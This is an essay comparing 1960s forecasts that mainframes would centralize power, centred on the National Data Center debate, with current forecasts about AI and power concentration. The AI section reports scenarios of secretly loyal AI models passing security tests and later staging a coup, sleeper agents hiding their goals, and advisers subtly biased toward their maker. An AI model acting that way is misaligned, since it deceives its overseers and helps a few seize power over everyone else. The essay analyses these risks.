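# Mistakes in mainframe-era forecasts of computer-driven centralization, and whether forecasts about AI and power repeat them

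## What did people in the mainframe era expect computers to do to power?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, many writers, legislators and computer scientists expected large computers to centralize power. In the United States, the warnings centred on a government file on every citizen, with tax returns, school grades, medical history and police record in one machine at the disposal of a few officials. These warnings reflected a broader expectation of power concentration, meaning a shift of control over important decisions to fewer people or organizations. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar forecasts. The older forecasts have had half a century to come true or fail, which is long enough to check how the forecasters reasoned and where they went wrong.

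The worry arose from mainframes, large and costly central computers that governments and big firms owned and many users shared. History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* recounts that in the 1960s a computer filled a room and only large organizations used one. The US Census Bureau was an early user, and engineers developed the Univac I for it in the early 1950s. Yorsz (1976) reports in *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* that one reel of magnetic tape could hold the contents of more than 100,000 punch cards, and that computers cut the time needed to process the 1960 census from what might have been several years to a few months.

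While records sat on cards, combining the files of two agencies took so much labour that hardly anyone tried. Acker (2025), in *How “Archive” Became a Verb*, argues that this drudgery had in effect protected people's privacy. Tape and fast processors did away with much of it. And since only a very large organization could own the machine that did the combining, it seemed natural to expect that one very large organization, most likely the federal government, would end up holding the combined records. (Management writers were asking a parallel question about head offices and branches, and engineers imagined a "computer utility" that would sell processing over wires much as power companies sell electricity.)

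### The National Data Center

These expectations came to focus on a proposal from economists who wanted better statistics. In 1959 the executive committee of the American Economic Association discussed how hard it was to get access to government data and referred the problem to the Social Science Research Council. The council set up a committee under Richard Ruggles of Yale, which spent about three years going from agency to agency.

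The April 1965 report of Ruggles's committee listed over 600 major data sets held by twenty federal agencies on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Kraus (2013) notes in *Statistical Déjà Vu* that researchers had trouble learning what data existed, although the public had paid for all of it. The committee asked the Bureau of the Budget, the office under the president that coordinated federal statistics, to establish a National Data Center. The centre would obtain copies of other agencies' tapes, keep them in usable order and, for a fee, run analyses for scholars. The plan took up less than two of the report's fifteen pages, but according to Yorsz, Ruggles wanted to bring everything the statistical agencies recorded about each person or business into a single integrated file.

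The Budget Bureau hired Edgar Dunn, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, to review the idea, and he reported at the end of 1965. Dunn thought the system's greatest failing was that nobody could reliably match one agency's records with another's, because each agency classified and formatted its data in its own way. Common standards would fix much of this without moving the tapes. Yet he also urged the bureau to collect 9,000 tapes quickly, for about $260,000, before the agencies destroyed them. Of these, 5,300 held tax data from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and 1,900 held social security records. He noted that the sum was small enough for the bureau to start under its existing authority, without asking Congress. Readers took the 9,000 tapes to be the start of something much bigger, and Dunn later admitted that he had never made his purpose clear.

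Ruggles, who did want large-scale centralization, persuaded the bureau's director, Charles Schultze, to appoint a third group. The economist Carl Kaysen chaired it, and Ruggles was a member and the principal author of its report. In October 1966 the Kaysen committee recommended putting all large-scale bodies of demographic, economic and social data into one facility and integrating them as far as feasible. It also recommended creating a Director of the Federal Statistical System in the Executive Office of the President. President Lyndon Johnson had announced the committee himself in December 1965, which may be why some later accounts, including Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, treat the centre as Johnson's own plan. Kraus and Yorsz trace the plan to the economists.

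Supporters of the data center had already lost the argument by October. In June 1966 Dunn had testified for a few hours before a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long of Missouri, whose main interest was bugging and wiretapping. Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey then chaired three days of hearings solely on the data center, starting on 26 July, in his House Special Subcommittee on Invasion of Privacy. He had just finished investigating the government's use of personality tests on job applicants.

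Gallagher called eight witnesses, and the four who came from outside government to assess the plan all criticized it. Charles Reich, a Yale law professor, gave the example of the evaluations he wrote for students. In a decentralized world, he said, an employer who read an unfavourable one could telephone him to ask what he had meant, and ten years later nobody would look for it. In a central file it would still be there, and somebody would use it because it was there. Two computer specialists, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, listed ways to make a data centre hard to break into but conceded that a clever programmer with access and time could defeat any of them. Baran advised making a break-in cost more than the information was worth.

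The officials defended the plan badly. Raymond Bowman, who headed the Budget Bureau's statistical office, could not distinguish a statistical record from an intelligence record to the subcommittee's satisfaction, and he did not seem to know about the 9,000 tapes. When asked why neither the Ruggles report nor the Dunn report discussed privacy, he replied that everyone working in the area had assumed it did not need discussing, and he apologized. After his Senate appearance, Dunn had written to colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had set off the controversy.

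Newspapers almost unanimously opposed the centre. Kraus reprints headlines such as "A Giant Peeping Tom" and "Computer as Big Brother", a reference to the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *1984*. *The New York Times* foresaw an "Orwellian nightmare". *The Wall Street Journal* was the only paper Yorsz found that ran an article in favour, and it followed that article with an editorial against. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, said in the *Los Angeles Times* that the centre would give the White House the power of a police state. Citizens wrote to the president, and the Daughters of the American Revolution passed a resolution against "a complete dossier" on every American. In this debate, a dossier meant a file that combined information about one person from many sources. According to History News Network, the historian Sarah Igo thinks the centre gave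 people a focus for their existing unease about computerized records.

They had some grounds for it. Long's subcommittee surveyed the agencies in 1966 and counted more than three billion records on individuals, although no data center existed. The Hedgehog Review's *Too Much Information* (2015) lists among them 264 million criminal histories and 280 million mental health records. Each figure exceeded the country's population at the time.

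Gallagher announced in March 1967 that Schultze had promised to take no further action until someone had fully studied the consequences. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress endorsed a statistical centre that summer, but was alone in doing so. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until the technical requirements for protecting privacy had been fully explored. If the government ever built one, the members wanted it to hold only aggregate data and answer to an independent commission. The government never built the centre, and Congress later wrote privacy laws.

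The critics had beaten a plan that had very few supporters. Bowman was lukewarm, Schultze was busy, and the Census Bureau, the only statistical agency that took an interest, had strong reservations about the plan's value. The bureau's chief statistician, Morris Hansen, thought that merging files on that scale was inefficient and much harder than Ruggles supposed. Yorsz concludes that public feeling would have stopped the centre even with better advocates. That is plausible, though his own interviews show that no agency was ready to fight for it.

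### What the proponents answered

The economists thought their critics had confused a statistical centre with an intelligence file. They said an investigator opens an intelligence file to learn about a particular person, while a statistician wants a table and has no use for the name once the table exists.

But the statistician needs the name until then. In Yorsz's example, an economist wants to know what multiple of its yearly income a family spends on a house. One agency has a tape of names, addresses and incomes, and another has a tape of names, addresses and house values. The economist does not care what any particular family earns, but can only get the answer by matching the two tapes family by family. Ruggles spent much of his testimony explaining this, but several congressmen thought a tape that kept the names already looked like an intelligence file.

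The proponents tried to reassure people by citing the Census Bureau's record. The bureau had collected personal answers for decades under strict confidentiality rules, and one of its division chiefs wrote in 1968 that there had not been a single scandal over the misuse of census records. Dunn testified in 1967 that the temptation to misuse a statistical system for intelligence purposes was smaller than people supposed. Ruggles argued that centralizing files could improve privacy where scattered offices had abused them. Kaysen conceded in 1967 that a data center carried risks, but he thought they were unlikely enough that the gain in economic and social knowledge outweighed them.

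Gallagher granted that nobody intended to compile dossiers. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), a summary for the Library of Congress, records the subcommittee's position that nobody had yet proposed a personal data bank, but that many people saw the statistical centre as a first step towards one. Gallagher worried about what an innocent centre might become "as the years roll by" and officials pressed to add more. He and his colleagues were also thinking of the IRS, whose tapes made up the largest part of Dunn's list. The Census Bureau kept its secrets well, but Yorsz judged the IRS's record abysmal.

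The dispute was about whether the customs that kept statistical records apart from police and tax files would survive once the records were stored together. Dunn and Ruggles had worked under those customs and trusted them. Yorsz, though sympathetic to both men, faults the statisticians for never asking how the customs might change inside a new, centralized organization. The question stayed open because the records were never brought together in such an organization.

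### The forecasters and their claims

Vance Packard, a popular author whose book *The Naked Society* (1964) had helped make privacy a public issue, was Gallagher's first witness. He listed the records that an ordinary life leaves behind: birth certificate, tax returns, school grades, driving record, credit file, hospital notes, even a moving company's inventory of the furniture. He argued that once computers brought these together, power would pass to the people in a position to "push computer buttons", because everyone else would fall to some extent under the control of the machine's managers. He suspected that an American Big Brother would turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than a dictator.

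Gallagher developed the same idea in a 1967 speech to the American Bar Association, partly adapted from Arthur Miller's Senate testimony. He said that if information is power, real power will lie with a few overzealous members of a bureaucratic elite, and elected officials and generals will have less than they appear to.

Miller, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave the most closely argued version. In *The National Data Center and Personal Privacy*, Miller (1967) first granted the benefits, such as remote access to medical data for doctors thousands of miles away. He argued that computers were becoming a new communications medium and would soon be connected by television links, satellites and lasers. He concluded, in a passage reprinted in Ius Mentis' *Pamflet tegen de bewaarplicht, uit 1967(!)* (2008), that the line between statistical and intelligence systems was "bound to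 be obliterated", so even a harmless centre could give a federal snooping system its "foot in the door".

Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) was among the most influential books of the period. Holt stresses Westin's attention to "data surveillance" and his definition of privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. This definition is useful here because it treats a loss of privacy as a loss of control, which can happen with or without a central file and whether the collector is a government agency or a shop.

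By 1975 forecasters had evidence of actual abuse. A whistleblower had exposed the Army's surveillance of American civilians, and Senator Frank Church was leading an inquiry into spying by the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the IRS. Church said on television that summer that a government could turn the new technology on its own people, and that no American would then have any privacy left. He called this an abyss from which there was no return. At Senate hearings the same year Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that the innocent pursuit of efficiency could end in an "information tyranny". Unlike most of the 1966 witnesses, Wiesner said that private interests would gain as well as government.

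Most of these people hedged their claims with a "might" or an "if". The table omits the hedges and lists the kind of finding that would count against each claim.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packard | July 1966 | Those who run the computers gain control over those whose records are in them | Organizations computerize their records and gain no added hold over people |
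| Gallagher | August 1966 | A statistical centre fills with identifiable records until it works as a store of dossiers | Statistical centres elsewhere stay statistical for decades |
| Gallagher | 1967 | Unelected officials with the data come to hold more real power than elected ones | Elected politicians keep control of the agencies that hold the data |
| Westin | 1967 | New technology erodes people's say over who learns what about them | People keep that say, or gain more of it |
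| Miller | November 1967 | The line between statistical and intelligence systems disappears | Statistical agencies keep their records out of investigators' hands |
| Church | 1975 | A government that turns its surveillance technology inward can end privacy altogether | Such a government tries and still misses much of what people do |
| Wiesner | 1975 | Power moves to the governments and private interests that can afford the technology | The technology spreads widely and its first owners lose their advantage |

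The claims about the National Data Center itself are hard to judge because the warnings helped to stop it. Its absence doesn't show whether Gallagher was right about what it would have become.

### Framing errors

Some forecasts of the time got the date wrong. In an August 1967 headline, reported in Gizmodo's *Enjoy Your Privacy; It’ll Be Gone In A Few Years (1967)*, a Kansas newspaper told readers to enjoy their privacy because it would be gone "In a Few Years". That same year, according to Acker, another observer said the data center had come to be seen as a plan to bring Orwell's *1984* forward to 1970. Mistakes about timing do little to weaken the underlying argument, which may still prove correct later.

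A framing error is more fundamental than a timing error because it concerns a forecast's underlying assumptions about where power comes from, what form surveillance takes, or who acts. It may lead legislators to guard against the wrong threat, rather than just act too early. Congress arguably did this in 1966. Lauer points out in *Database Panic* that while Congress was denouncing a government database that did not exist, private credit bureaus already had the American public under surveillance and were computerizing their files.

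Five framing errors recur in the mainframe-era forecasts:

1. Forecasters read power off the hardware, and took it that the few organizations able to own a large computer would therefore dominate everyone else.
2. They pictured surveillance as one central file, so that preventing the file seemed to prevent the surveillance.
3. They overlooked what people disclose willingly, and what firms gain by collecting it.
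4. They assumed that systems work as designed, and that a machine meant to know everything about a citizen would actually do so.
5. They treated an early policy victory as permanent.

Not every contemporary made these mistakes, and some people who made one avoided another. Baran told Gallagher's subcommittee that the danger was many remote-access systems becoming interconnected, and Dunn had already argued that matching records mattered more than housing them together. Gallagher later took a similar view, and by 1968 he was comparing data banks to the early railroads and telephone companies, which had started out separate and then joined up. Senator Long warned that a debate concerned only with government interests might create "a form of Frankenstein monster", and Miller (1969), in *Personal Privacy in the Computer Age*, thought that regulation might have to cover private as well as public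 uses of computers. When Gallagher listed the dangers of a data center in 1967, he listed errors in the data and distortions from malfunctioning equipment first, before any deliberate misuse. In his 1971 book *The Assault on Privacy*, Miller called the defeat of the National Data Center largely a Pyrrhic victory.

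## What do present forecasts say about AI and power?

Packard and Gallagher feared that the officials running the computers would know too much about everyone else. Most present forecasts about AI and power focus first on who does the work. A president or chief executive needs thousands of people to carry out a decision, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do all of that work, people could no longer block the decision by refusing. These forecasts still include surveillance, usually as one tool among several.

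Most of the forecasters write about AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. They disagree about when such systems will arrive, who will control them and whether anyone will need to break the law to take power. A few writers see power concentrating through the AI that firms already sell, and others doubt that AI will concentrate power much.

### Coups without human supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail how a small group, or even one person, could suddenly seize power by relying on AI systems in place of human supporters. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and that such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

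The paper points out that dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers have to fight, civil servants have to administer, and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. AI systems that outdid the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that could also control robots, would end this dependence. The paper describes three ways a small group could exploit that.

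One is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys a single leader. In the military example, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that makes a coup possible. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. In a civilian version, a popular president replaces much of the executive branch with AI systems that make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the AI systems continue the work.

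Davidson and his co-authors don't think AI systems would be slavishly loyal by default. They expect strong pressure, above all in the armed forces, for systems that obey the law. Their worry is that leaders with existing authority will push the other way and sometimes win. (How obedient such systems would really be is a separate matter.)

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. In the paper's scenario, a chief executive replaces his company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually some of these models pass an army's security tests, are deployed, and later stage a coup. The paper cites "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, as evidence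 that hidden loyalties are possible.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which executives or officials keep the best AI systems to themselves, giving security or productivity as the reason. They could then develop weapons without employees who might alert the public, hack into the army's machines, or plan an ordinary coup much better. They may not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

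All of this depends on AI well beyond what existed in 2025. The paper notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years. It calculates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, provided each copy needed no more processing than a human brain. The introduction calls the risk significant without putting a number on it, and the paper argues that early precautions could make it very low. It recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

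### A lead that keeps growing

A coup of this kind could happen with several AI companies of similar strength, but Davidson and his co-authors think the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain how a project or country might get that far ahead. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, the improved systems improve it further, and capabilities rise very fast.

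Their argument rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. The compute, or processing capacity, used in notable AI training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2010. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these increase effective training more than tenfold a year. The AI company Anthropic informally estimates that improvements developers make after the initial training add perhaps another threefold, which brings the total above thirtyfold.

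While AI does only a small share of the world's research, these rates hardly affect total research effort. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would then probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They see "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans by 2035.

They use a toy model to show why this could concentrate power. Let an economy's size at time *t* be e^(t^n), and let country A be ahead of country B on the same curve by a time *c*. A's economy is then larger than B's by a factor of e^((t+c)^n − t^n). With n = 1 (ordinary exponential growth), this factor stays at e^c, so A's relative lead never changes. With n = 2 and c = 1, the factor becomes e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. A's relative lead grows even though the countries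 differ only in when they started. They offer these numbers as an illustration and do not estimate *n*.

A leader could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up critical minerals and sites for power generation before others saw their value, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear, or use its influence to shape regulation. They also expect automated armies and bureaucracies to make rulers less dependent on their supporters, much as Davidson and his co-authors do. Such a regime might last a very long time, because it could store a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of it. At the extreme, a single country, company or person could hold almost all the power in the world.

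Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario of this kind with dates. It begins in 2029, when an invented American company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government fears losing to China and puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

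By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI that would put 60 per cent of the compute behind American AI systems under one owner. The council's economic models predict disaster if he blocks it, so he drops the idea. Those models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced systems can't detect the bias. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives could now take over the council openly, but they don't because the advice they control already produces the decisions they want.

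Hadshar calls the scenario very stylized and says things could go many other ways, so its dates illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions. She cites top AI researchers' estimate of a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and notes that several company heads expected human-level AI within a few years. She considers the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning" but far from certain.

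Her threshold is also high, because she means a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. When she wrote, no country earned more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earned even 1 per cent. Seizing one government would therefore be a step towards that outcome but could still fall far short of it.

### Losing influence without a coup

Hadshar describes a scenario in which power becomes concentrated without anyone sending in troops. She thinks this could happen through a mixture of power grabs, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, meaning anything that makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and to act together.

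The economic part starts with the size of workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and managers of projects and companies this large have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable. A company with an AI workforce could avoid this. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Elections might continue, but Hadshar thinks change could come too fast for them to have much effect.

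Epistemic interference could be deliberate or accidental. A company might use AI to tailor its lobbying to each member of Congress, or people might come to rely on AI advisers that are slightly biased towards the firm that built them. Hadshar describes this as the least studied of her mechanisms and doubts that it could cause extreme concentration of power by itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people in general could lose power without anyone acting maliciously. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarize it, competition has usually served people well because firms, governments and cultures needed human participation, but after an intelligence explosion they might need it less and less. People would then hand over one function after another to AI systems that did the job better. Each transfer could be voluntary and sensible on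 its own, and an organization that held back would lose ground to others. As the transfers accumulated, humans would lose influence over their own institutions, and no particular group of people would have to gain it.

In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues that AI is already concentrating power in large technology firms, even without an intelligence explosion. Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and computation. This favored firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which had both, as well as the money to hire researchers. New challengers appeared in 2023, but two years later the institute found much the same firms in charge, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic.

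The institute also describes a shift of power from individuals to the organizations that use AI on them. Banks, employers and courts have used automated systems to make decisions about people for more than a decade. Often these people don't know that a system has judged them, and when they do, they can't find out how it reached its decision or challenge the result. According to the institute, the harm occurs "whether or not the technology even works well", so this forecast, unlike some others, doesn't depend on superhuman AI. In 2025, though, the institute called the AI boom a bubble and AI firms' power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption".

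### A laboratory head's warnings

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made some of the shortest-range forecasts. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believed in January 2026 that the world was a year or two from "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a huge number of AI systems working together, each as able as a Nobel laureate in many fields. He added that the trend behind the forecast was not certain to continue.

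Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios was reporting on, lists four ways to seize or hold power with such systems. A government could use swarms of armed drones to defeat other armies and follow its own citizens. It could have AI read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so outright. Personalized AI agents that had known someone for years could shape that person's opinions. An AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise on how to combine these methods. Like Davidson and his co-authors, he thinks autocracies have so far had to rely on human subordinates, who will not follow every order.

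Amodei ranks the possible culprits. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come second. They have safeguards against turning their armed forces on their own people, but he fears that tools needing so few operators could bypass them. He puts non-democratic countries that host large data centres but don't build frontier models third. He ranks AI companies last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, though he thinks one could use its products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users. He admits that this point is awkward for him to make. His ranking also matches his company's policy, since Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and he wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

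Amodei doubts the view that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-powered conqueror. He thinks a strong enough AI might find the submarines or disable the warning satellites, or that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present an obvious moment to retaliate. He also thinks defences could improve along with attacks only if the defenders had comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on whether several powers keep pace with one another. Even if they did, he writes, the world could divide into rival autocracies, each repressing its own population, as in Orwell's *1984*.

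Amodei has since also voiced concern about his own industry. In February 2026, Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that he was uneasy about power becoming concentrated among AI companies "overnight" and by accident. In his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns of "a surprise seizure of power" by governments or companies. He compares AI firms with the East India Company and the American giants of the late nineteenth century, which captured the state or came to resemble one. He now doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies. His timeline had changed little, and he wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for only another year or two.

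### Reasons to expect less concentration

Hadshar also lists forces that could work against concentration of power. Developers might shift from very expensive training toward extra computation when a model answers a question, which smaller companies could afford. An intelligence explosion might never happen, or it might fizzle out and let laggards catch up. Competition for customers could put good models in everyone's hands, and AI could help governments consult their citizens directly. Regulation might spread the gains. Would-be dictators might hesitate to use an AI system that could turn on them. Nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose if a tiny group took control, so they have reason to resist if they can see it coming.

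In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They reject the picture of AI that most of these forecasts share, and object that both utopian and dystopian visions tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that other forecasters often treat as one. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. Laboratory progress speeds up only invention. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to trail capabilities by decades, because institutions and regulators move slowly. If they are right, no army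 or civil service will replace its people within a few years of a breakthrough, however capable the models are.

*AI as Normal Technology* forecasts that people and organizations will remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. It presents this as the median outcome and gives no probabilities, but its introduction promises predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take a related position in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They doubt that even human-level AI would make a bureaucracy without humans possible.

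Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about power. In slides on the essay, Narayanan advises people to fear unchecked capitalism more than superintelligence. He adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate power in companies and governments. Hadshar concedes a similar risk in her own proposals, since closer government oversight could make it harder for an AI company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

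In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) accepts that control over AI is becoming more centralized but forecasts a different result. He argues that centralized organizations are good at refining a known technology but bad at finding the next one, because breakthroughs come from many people trying different things. The Soviet Union put the first man in space but then fell behind in computing, where its planned technology city, Zelenograd, could not match Silicon Valley. Japan's car workers were 17 per cent more productive than America's by 1980, yet the country stalled when innovation moved to software. The United States did well in that period partly because its competition authorities had opened up markets dominated by IBM and AT&T.

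Frey worries that AI is becoming concentrated in large firms in both leading AI powers. China increasingly favours politically reliable conglomerates. In the United States, established firms lobby for rules that protect them, contracts stop employees from joining rivals, and the largest companies buy stakes in promising start-ups. By his figures, Nvidia makes about 92 per cent of the specialized chips used to train large language models, and the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI holds about 70 per cent of the commercial market for those models. He expects concentration on this scale to stifle the progress that would make AI worth controlling. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, expect concentrated control of AI research to produce faster and faster progress for whoever is ahead.

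### The forecasts compared

Few of these writers say what would prove them wrong, so most entries in the table's last column are inferred from the mechanism each forecast depends on.

| Forecast | Who gains power | By what means | By when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI projects | AI systems with open or secret loyalty to them, or exclusive access to the best models | Once AI surpasses top experts, plausibly 5 or 10 years from 2025 | Armies and governments automate widely, yet no leader can make the systems carry out illegal orders |
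| MacAskill and Moorhouse | The country, company or person in the lead | Runaway research progress, which the leader turns into military and economic dominance | A serious chance of the necessary AI within a decade of 2025 | AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up only a little, or rivals keep pace |
| Hadshar | A few executives and officials | Power grabs, extreme wealth and interference with public understanding | 2029 to 2035 in an illustrative scenario | Competition and regulation spread access and income as AI replaces workers |
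| Kulveit and colleagues | No particular group; people in general lose influence | Institutions hand functions to AI systems one by one | After an intelligence explosion, with no fixed date | Institutions stop needing human labour and still answer to the public |
| AI Now Institute | Large technology firms and the organizations that use AI on people | Control of data, computation and capital, and decisions that people cannot contest | Already under way in 2025 | Independent newcomers displace the leading firms, and people gain the means to challenge automated decisions |
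| Amodei | The Chinese Communist Party first, then other governments and AI companies | Autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI strategy | Powerful AI within a year or two of 2026, if trends hold | Powerful AI arrives and governments that have it gain no firmer hold over their people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No sudden winner; people and organizations keep control | Slow adoption under human supervision | Over decades | AI replaces most staff in armies, courts or ministries within a few years |
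| Frey | Established firms and politically favoured conglomerates, over a stagnating technology | Barriers to competition that stop experimentation | No date | A highly centralized AI industry goes on producing breakthroughs |

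## Did centralized computers centralize power?

Forecasters in the mainframe era often based their predictions about the distribution of power on the price of computers. A large computer did more work per dollar than a small one, so they expected organizations to share a few large computers. They thought records and clerical work would move to wherever those computers were, and that the people who ran the computers would take over decisions from others.

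This argument uses "centralized" in more than one sense. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, distinguishes location, function and control. Location means where the machines are. Function means which unit does a job. A division might keep its own accounts and report only totals to headquarters, or it might send every figure there. Control means who makes the decisions. The price of hardware directly affects only location. A company could keep all its computers in one basement and let each division choose what to run on them, or put a computer in every branch and have head office choose every program. Anyone who predicted from the price of mainframes that power would concentrate was assuming that centralizing the machines would also centralize control.

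### Why one large machine beat several small ones

In 1950, Herbert Grosch, who worked at the Watson Scientific Computing Laboratory at Columbia University, discovered a relationship between the speed and cost of computers, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert Reuben John Grosch*. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reprints the 1953 passage in which he stated it. He wrote that a multiplication on a desk calculator used to cost one cent and now cost about four, while one of the new big machines could do a million multiplications in an hour for $400, or twenty-five for a cent. He proposed a general rule, which he called Grosch's law, that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, you must do it a hundred times as fast.

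By his own figures, multiplications went from four cents each to twenty-five for a cent. That is a hundred times cheaper, so under the rule the big machine should be ten thousand times faster. This fits if a person with a desk calculator did about a hundred multiplications an hour.

People usually state Grosch's law in terms of the whole machine, saying that computing power rises with the square of cost. This follows from Grosch's rule that the cost of one calculation is proportional to 1/√*S*, where *S* is the computer's speed. The number of calculations the computer does in an hour is proportional to *S*, so the cost of running it for an hour is proportional to *S* × 1/√*S*, or √*S*. Speed is therefore proportional to the square of the hourly cost.

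Suppose that ten departments each have $100,000 to spend on computing (these figures are invented), and that a $100,000 machine provides one unit of computing power. If every department buys its own machine, they have ten units in total. If they pool the money and buy one machine for $1 million, it costs ten times as much as a small one and provides 10², or 100, units. If they need only ten units, they can share a machine that costs √10 times $100,000, about $316,000, and save more than two-thirds of their combined budget.

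If *n* departments share a machine, they get *n* times as much computing power for the same money. Under the formula, this advantage grows without limit as more users join. But the formula leaves out the cost of carrying data to and from the machine, the cost of programs, and the time people spend waiting for their turn.

Grosch's law described the hardware of its time fairly well. Kenneth Knight compared the speeds and costs of computers from 1953 to 1961, and Shape of Code notes that his results came close to the law. King reports that later tests also supported it. He adds that until the late 1970s, writers on the subject agreed almost unanimously that centralized computing saved money. A department that wanted its own machine had to argue that it would get better service, and usually lost.

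### The computer utility and the recentralized firm

Some people applied the same logic to the whole country. By the mid-1960s engineers were developing timesharing, in which a large computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. With enough terminals, a "computer utility" could serve the public. History of Computer Communications quotes Manley Irwin, who wrote in 1966 that within ten years data centres were expected to sell computing power to the public much as power companies sold electricity. If the analogy held, most people would buy computation from a few suppliers and own no computer.

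The industry took the idea seriously. General Electric projected that 75 per cent of all computers would support timesharing by 1970, and even IBM, which came to the idea late, thought timesharing would make up 30 per cent of the computer market. *Business Week* forecast timesharing sales of $2.5 billion in five years, 125 times the $20 million sold in 1968. But IBM struggled to build timesharing systems, and its first, the System 360/67, was incompatible with the rest of the 360 range.

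Later writers kept returning to one forecast about companies, "Management in the 1980s", which Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published in the *Harvard Business Review* in November 1958. Participatory management and delegating decisions were then in fashion. Leavitt and Whisler thought executives had delegated largely because their firms had grown too big to follow from the top, and that computers and management science would let them follow events again. They therefore predicted that by the late 1980s large firms would recentralize, with fewer middle managers and with top managers doing more of the planning and innovating.

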